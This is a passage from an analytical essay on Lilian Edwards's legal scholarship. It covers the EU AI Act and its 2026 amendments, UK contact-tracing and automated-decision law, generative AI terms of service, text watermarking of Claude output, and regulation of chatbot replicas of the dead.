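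The Act has no ombudsman or citizens' jury, though its advisory forum includes civil society alongside industry and academics. The Commission's AI Office comes closest to Edwards's central body. The 2026 amendments put it in sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and act on complaints from the public. If a national authority asks it to step in, it must say within four months whether it will, but it has no such deadline for complaints from the public.

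### Fixed lists or reviewable criteria

Edwards thought the lists of banned and high-risk uses were political compromises, despite the draft's claim to be risk-based. For example, the Council's November 2021 text added insurance and digital critical infrastructure to the high-risk list with little explanation. Emotion recognition mostly stayed off the list, although many experts regard it as unscientific.

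Draft Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the list within the existing eight areas if they were at least as risky as those already there. That comparison would be hard to make without knowing why the original uses were on the list. Edwards proposed adapting the criteria in draft Article 7 and using them for the initial classification as well. Ideally, an outside body would certify the result, and a court or regulator could review it.

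The Commission replied that a fixed list was a strength, because a company could look up its product and see how the Act treated it. There was also a constitutional difficulty, because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the rules of the single market, and the Act's first stated purpose is to improve how that market works (Council of the EU, 2024). Edwards accepted that this might require lists fixed in advance. If every provider judged its own risks, some would be too optimistic and others would cheat, while outside checks would add cost and delay.

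The final Act oddly mixes the two approaches. It keeps the list in Annex III, but Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that its listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. A listed system that profiles people always stays high-risk. The Act thus uses criteria to exempt listed systems, and leaves the first judgment to the provider, which has the most to gain from an exemption. This arrangement has the weakness Edwards saw in self-assessment and lacks the outside certification she had suggested.

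Regulators can at least check how a provider uses this exemption, because the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final amendments kept it with less paperwork. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by February 2026 but were still in draft that summer, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

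Edwards's examples fared better than her general proposal. Emotion recognition is now on the high-risk list, and the Act mostly bans it at work and in schools. The list also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. These changes address her concerns about particular systems, but they came from the same political bargaining she had criticised.

### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

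Edwards counted 80 mentions of risks to fundamental rights in the draft, but it required no full assessment of those risks. The essential requirements covered only high-risk systems and barely addressed interests such as freedom of thought or due process. They also focused on individuals, but an algorithm can create groups that discrimination law does not recognise.

Edwards called the draft Act a step backwards from the GDPR, which she said already required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for every machine-learning system that processes personal data. This overstates the GDPR, which requires a DPIA only when processing is likely to pose a high risk. Elsewhere in the opinion, she accepted that some AI systems might not need one.

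Edwards proposed that each system undergo an impact assessment before use, covering groups, society and the environment as well as individual rights. The assessment would also cover whether the system worked and whether anyone needed it at all. Affected people would contribute, and the results would be public, partly so that smaller companies could reuse them. Accredited outsiders would check the assessment, unless regular audits after release could protect people equally well.

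Edwards had more doubts about impact assessments than about any other proposal. A company might have to classify its system, assess its impact, certify it and complete a DPIA, and deployers would feel the cost most. She joked that the proposal itself might need an impact assessment. She recommended the assessments "with some hesitancy", because nobody had agreed what they should contain and they produce no accountability unless someone can act on the findings. She also suggested that AI might be too broad for one set of aims, and that separate assessments for fields such as health or employment might work better.

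One way to cut the cost was to narrow the Act to machine learning. EDRi and Access Now, another digital rights group, had already warned that this could seriously harm fundamental rights. Edwards cited the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, which campaigners had got banned although it did not use advanced machine learning. But she also noted Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument that if the Act covered nearly all software but regulated only a little of it, it might stop member states from passing stricter laws on the rest. The final definition is a compromise that still includes expert systems but leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a crude points system for detecting fraud.

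Article 27 of the final Act introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment, though a much more limited one than Edwards wanted. It applies to most listed high-risk systems when the deployer is a public body or a private company providing public services. It also applies to credit scoring and to life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, who might be harmed, and how it will respond if harm occurs. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to carry out the assessment.

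Deployers must send the results of their fundamental rights impact assessments to the market surveillance authority, but no outside body has to approve them. Consultation with affected people is optional. Public authorities publish only a summary. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argued in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI could affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

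The complaint about duplication has had more success. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can reuse the relevant parts of its DPIA, and the AI Office must supply a questionnaire. This follows Edwards's advice to find the overlaps, but it could encourage the box-ticking that in 2017 she and Veale feared DPIAs would lead to.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments began as part of the wider Digital Omnibus package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU then separated and fast-tracked them, so that they would take effect before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They came into force with six days to spare. The main dates are now as follows:

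| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the right to complain, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
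| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and some of its transparency rules apply, but Articles 25 and 27 do not yet bind anyone. People can complain under Article 85, but not that a hiring system breaches the high-risk duties, because those duties have not started.

The amendments also weakened the duty on companies to train their staff about AI, reduced paperwork for smaller firms, and moved machinery out of the Act's main regime into separate rules. Under another change, a provider that has lawfully sold one "unit" of a high-risk system before the new rules start can keep selling the same type and model without complying until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption makes sense for a machine that leaves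 the factory finished, such as a dishwasher, but with AI it rewards companies for releasing products early and leaves regulators to argue about which updates count as significant changes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendments from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provided more time. Edwards's and Raposo's criticisms can both be true, since a law can impose heavy requirements on a credit-scoring company and very few on an advertiser.

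### From the Brussels effect to the "Mar-a-Lago effect"

Edwards told Solicitors Journal in October 2025 that the Act is "very limited", though people often wrongly believe it regulates all of AI. She said it covers a few banned practices, listed high-risk uses, general-purpose models and some labelling, but leaves out social media, algorithmic advertising and search. She is right about the high-risk duties, but her description is a little too sweeping overall. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation can apply to an advertising system, and another EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulates the largest platforms and search engines.

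In 2022 Edwards thought the Act was quite likely to become a global model, as the GDPR had. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". Companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe often find it simpler to follow them everywhere, and other governments then copy the rules. By 2025 she saw a "Mar-a-Lago effect", named after Donald Trump's Florida estate, working against it. She meant the resistance to EU regulation from Trump, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, and she noted that industry bodies were already trying to pause or dilute the Act.

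The delay that followed fits her description, but that does not show American pressure caused it. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

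## Generative AI and British policy, 2020 to 2026

In the spring of 2020, the British government was building a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19, and considering "immunity certificates" for people who had recovered. Edwards responded with the Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill, a model law she hoped Parliament would adopt. She drafted it two years before she criticised the Commission's proposed AI Act. A Polish translation, *Karta praw* (Edwards, 2020), lists the ten people she consulted: Michael Veale, Orla Lynskey, Rachel Coldicutt, Nora Ni Loideain, Frederike Kaltheuner, Marion Oswald, Rossana Ducato, Burkhard Schafer, Elizabeth Renieris and Aileen McHarg.

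The campaign group Open Rights Group summarised the Bill's main rules in *Contact tracing and immunity passports must respect privacy*. Nobody could punish a person for leaving their phone at home or not running the app. Without due safeguards, nobody could make people install the app or show a certificate, or reuse the data. The Bill would also have created an independent Coronavirus Safeguarding Commissioner. Its drafters argued for it on practical grounds as well as on rights. The government thought 50–60% of the population had to use the app, and the drafters expected more people to do so if they trusted that insurers, marketers and employers would never see the data.

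Data protection law did not clearly cover the problem that worried them most. It governs what a controller does with personal data, but an employer who sends home any worker without the app may not need to collect any. King's College London's *Will the government's contact tracing app be legal?* pointed out that the British app had no safeguard against this, whereas Australia had banned such pressure by ministerial order, and an employer there had been unable to force its workers to use the Australian app.

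BIICL's *Parliament must legislate on the government's plans for contact tracing apps* reported that Edwards warned MPs on 28 April of a "mass land grab in extensive state surveillance". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then wrote its own draft bill, which also included an independent commissioner. Its chair, Harman (2020), sent the bill to the health secretary on 7 May and called the current law unsatisfactory. Hancock (2020) refused two weeks later, writing that the app was voluntary, that existing data protection and human rights law was enough, and that an ethics advisory board would review the work. His reply covered what the state would require, but not requirements that a landlord or employer might impose. Edwards sat on the advisory board, according to Darbyshire (2020) in *Do We Need a Coronavirus (Safeguards) Act 2020?*.

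The government did give way on the app's design. The first version would have sent users' contacts to a central NHS server. Veale had helped to design an alternative, DP-3T, that kept the matching on people's phones, and Apple and Google built a similar system. Ministers dropped the central version on 18 June 2020, and the app that launched in September used the decentralised design. University College London's *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally and protecting citizens from surveillance overreach* gives Veale's work part of the credit for the change, though the university wrote it to demonstrate the impact of its research. The new design removed the database that could have been misused, but an employer could still demand to see the app. Certificates also came back for a few weeks from December 2021, when nightclubs and large events in England had to ask for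 proof of vaccination or a negative test, and there was no commissioner to oversee the checks.

### Automated decisions after Brexit

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and from 2021 ministers looked for ways to loosen its requirements. A Conservative bill would have replaced the data protection impact assessment with a less strict duty, but the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept impact assessments unchanged and rewrote the rules on automated decisions.

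The old Article 22 banned solely automated decisions that had serious effects, with narrow exceptions. In the UK version, Articles 22A to 22D keep a similar ban mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other data, a company can rely on almost any legal ground, including its own legitimate interests. It must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

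For the loan applicant on £24,000 in Edwards and Veale's 2017 example, the practical safeguards look much the same as before, but the lender no longer needs special permission to leave a human out of the decision. It can automate first, and the applicant then has to find the time to object, which is the burden Edwards and Veale had warned about. British courts may consider the EU rulings of 2023 and 2025 on credit scores and explanations, but don't have to follow them.

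One change in the Act helps with a problem from the 2017 article by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A decision should therefore no longer escape the rules just because an official signs whatever the computer suggests. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition would undo much of the benefit.

Rewriting Article 22 does nothing about weak enforcement, which remained Edwards's main complaint about data protection.

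### "Innovation, innovation, innovation"

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 set out a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields, and there would be no AI statute. Edwards complained to Solicitors Journal in 2025 that successive governments had chanted the word "innovation" through endless white papers but almost never defined it. Sometimes they meant help for small firms, sometimes open-source software or higher productivity.

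She also rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. She argued that people will avoid AI if they think it lies or harms children, just as nobody would buy cars that regularly burst into flames. Large companies like certainty too. A senior Google lawyer once told her that the company did not care what Europe's rules were, saying "we just want them the same everywhere". This is good evidence for harmonising rules but weaker evidence for strict ones, since uniformly lax rules would suit Google just as well.

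Edwards used copyright as an example of a policy that is presented as pro-growth but in fact favours one industry over another. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and musicians and authors fought the plan while the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. Edwards said ministers were gambling the creative industries, which currently make far more money than AI, on the chance that AI might produce growth. She blamed a lack of expertise, saying that few ministers or MPs have worked in science or technology, so they depend on others for advice and listen too readily to industry. She had watched them chase Bitcoin, blockchain and the metaverse before AI, each time promising that Britain would be "world-leading".

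When the EU finished the AI Act, Edwards was frustrated that Britain was not aligning with it. Her reason was commercial. Britain mostly deploys AI that others have built, and its successful AI companies tend to end up in American hands. A British firm that sells AI into Europe has to follow the Act anyway, so a separate British regime would save it little. (She had recently warned a friend, who was excited about checking Scottish land titles with ChatGPT, to supervise it properly.)

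By October 2025 American hostility to EU rules had changed Edwards's view of tactics. She said Britain could now present itself as a friendlier home for US platforms and that staying out "may turn out to be lucky", though it had been politics and not strategy. But in the same interview she said innovation depended on sensible regulation, and her point about exporters still stood.

Staying out of the Act has so far made less difference than either side of that argument might suggest. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, so a rejected job applicant in Lyon cannot use them yet either. The more immediate difference is in data protection, where the old Article 22 still applies to an applicant in Lyon but no longer to one in Leeds.

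The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had backed legislation on contact tracing in 2020, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after taking over 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody co-ordinating them, so that some people harmed by AI would get no redress. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It also found that AI developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and are badly placed to spot risks.

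This is very close to what Edwards wrote about the draft AI Act in 2022, and it bears on her description of Britain. If the country consists mostly of deployers, a regime that leaves them with the liability is bad for its businesses as well as for the public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the rest. The government had two months to respond.

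### Who carries the risk in the small print

Companies pass liability on through contracts, which Edwards had begun studying soon after ChatGPT appeared. Between January and March 2023 she ran a pilot study with Igor Szpotakowski, Gabriele Cifrodelli, Joséphine Sangaré and James Stewart. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reported the results. "Private ordering" is rule-making by companies through contracts and policies. The team argued that it was probably the most significant form of governance for generative AI at the time, because legislation was slow to arrive and slower to take effect.

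They chose 13 services, large and small, from several countries. Six produced text, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Baidu's Ernie Bot, four made images, and three made audio or video. They read the terms, the privacy policies and sometimes the community guidelines by hand. They also wanted the contracts of firms that build on other companies' models, such as the legal service Harvey, but could not get them because of commercial secrecy. The team described the results as qualitative, and the terms kept changing during the study.

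On copyright, users owned the output in 11 of the 13 services, though in four of those the provider took back an extensive licence to use it. Baidu claimed ownership, though possibly only of its infrastructure, and the position at one service was unclear. If an output infringed someone else's copyright, the user was responsible. According to the paper's text, this applied to every service studied, but its table shows it for ten and has no finding for Bard, CLOVA Studio or DeepL. Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". OpenAI required users to cover its losses from claims arising out of their use of ChatGPT. None of the services admitted that the way it had trained its model might be at fault.

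In *Copyright and Generative AI*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, the team called this a "Faustian bargain". Users get both the output and the legal risk, although the risk comes almost entirely from training data they cannot inspect. They may also be accepting that liability in exchange for ownership of something copyright does not protect, because courts and regulators have mostly declined to treat AI models as authors.

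Privacy got less attention. Nine of the 13 policies mentioned the GDPR, but most of the boilerplate concerned subscribers' own data and did not address the harder question of people whose data developers had scraped from the web. OpenAI gave no legal ground for its processing until Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, which suggests that the regulator's order had more effect than the GDPR alone. When the team looked again at the end of that year, 12 of the 13 services had updated their policies. Nine still offered only an email address for complaints, and two did not offer even that.

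Edwards and her co-authors explained the pattern as a "platformisation paradigm". Around 2000, American and European law protected companies that hosted other people's material because it regarded them as neutral messengers. A host was generally not liable for a user's illegal post if it removed the post once it knew about it. Generative AI companies behaved as if they were hosts too. They blamed the user for the output, accepted takedown notices and banned repeat infringers. But unlike a host, which stores what its users provide, an AI company produces the output with its own model, and the user supplies only the prompt.

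The EU's Digital Services Act now requires hosting services to publish clear terms, respect users' fundamental rights when enforcing them, and give reasons for removing material. Larger platforms must also offer appeals. Generative AI services mostly fall outside these rules unless a company builds them into something already covered, such as a large search engine. Midjourney could therefore tell its users "We are not a democracy" and ban them as it saw fit. Edwards and colleagues wanted the EU to extend the Digital Services Act to generative AI models. They also considered consumer law on unfair terms, and China's system, in which the regulator sees a service's terms before the service can open to the public.

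The evidence shows the pattern more clearly than the motive. Small companies seemed to have copied their terms from social media sites, and a lawyer told to minimise risk would write much the same clauses without any theory of neutrality. The terms also cannot make a company a host. They bind its users, but a novelist whose work appears in an output can still sue the company, which may then try to recover its losses from the user.

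A much larger American study supports the part about risk. For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) collected the terms of 86 products between January and May 2025, and at least two research assistants read each set. The terms of 75 products (87%) required users to indemnify the provider. Only two sets of terms, those for Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, included a promise to indemnify users in some circumstances if an output infringed copyright.

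Ownership was less uniform than in the pilot. Users owned the outputs in 66.3% of the products, while about a quarter of the terms did not mention users' rights, and four products gave paying customers better rights than free ones. The "Faustian bargain" therefore describes many services, but others require an indemnity from users without clearly giving them ownership in return. Newman and Sawicki recommended making some one-sided terms void and penalising companies that use too many of them, because an unenforceable clause can still deter users from making a claim. This usefully adds to Edwards's proposal, since few users of a €10 subscription will pay a lawyer to find out which clauses are void.

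### Watermarks and what they show

Article 50 of the AI Act gives providers one duty that they cannot pass to users in this way, which is to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it as artificial. When Anthropic announced that it would mark text from its model Claude, a journalist asked Edwards about the reaction, and she answered at length in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), on CREATe's blog.

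It is easier to mark the origin of images than of text. A company can attach a cryptographically signed record of where an image file came from, using a standard called C2PA, and tampering with a mark embedded in the picture tends to leave traces. People often edit text, merge it and move it between programs, mostly for good reasons, and a record attached to the original file does not stay with the words. Anthropic therefore watermarks text with a method similar to Google's SynthID. A language model writes by choosing one small unit of text after another, with some randomness in each choice. The watermark steers these choices in a systematic way that a reader won't notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern.

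A detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Anthropic says that the mark is not conclusive and does not establish the text's full origin. Readers cannot use it to tell a novel that Claude wrote from one that a novelist wrote and asked Claude to tidy up. Small businesses and fiction writers complained about this because they feared that readers would take their work for machine-made "slop". They also argued that Anthropic was going further than the Act required.

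Edwards mostly sided with Anthropic. Article 50 does not require or forbid a mark where AI only assists with standard editing, and she thought a mark limited to wholly artificial text would be almost useless. The mark is meant to alert people that text may be artificial, not to identify its author. She saw readers inferring too much from it as a problem of social norms, not Anthropic's fault. This is fair to Anthropic, which was open about the limits, but it does little to help the novelist. As with copyright, users bear the consequences of the provider's design choices.

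She had wider doubts about labelling. She expected ordinary people to accept labels that software adds automatically, the unscrupulous to evade them, and people who object on free-speech grounds to find services that do not use them. If she is right, the labels will mostly appear on content from people with nothing to hide, and a missing label will prove very little.

### Ghostbots

Labelling a voice as artificial helps even less when everyone already knows that it is. In *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), Edina Harbinja, Edwards and Marisa McVey examined chatbots, deepfakes and other digital replicas of the dead. A company or a relative can build one from the messages, photographs and recordings a person leaves behind. The replica might comfort a widow, but it might also distress the rest of the family, reveal secrets or say things the dead person never said.

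Edwards and Harbinja had been writing since 2013 about "post-mortem privacy", a person's interest in what happens to their reputation, dignity and secrets after death. The law gives it little protection. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, although EU countries may make their own rules, and British data protection law covers only living people. A person's claim for defamation also ends when they die. Heirs can inherit the copyright in someone's letters, but that gives control to the family, and a family member may be the one who wants the ghostbot. A New York law on digital replicas of dead performers took effect in 2021, but it was written with celebrities in mind. The AI Act may require a company to tell mourners that a ghostbot is artificial, but this does not protect a dead person who would have hated the idea.

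Harbinja, Edwards and McVey suggested that people should be able to put a binding "do not bot me" request in their wills. This would leave the choice to the person being imitated. It would need legislation, because a wish in a will does not by itself bind a technology company that already holds the data, and a living person would need the right to enforce it. It would not protect people who die without a will, including most of the young, who tend to leave the most material to copy.
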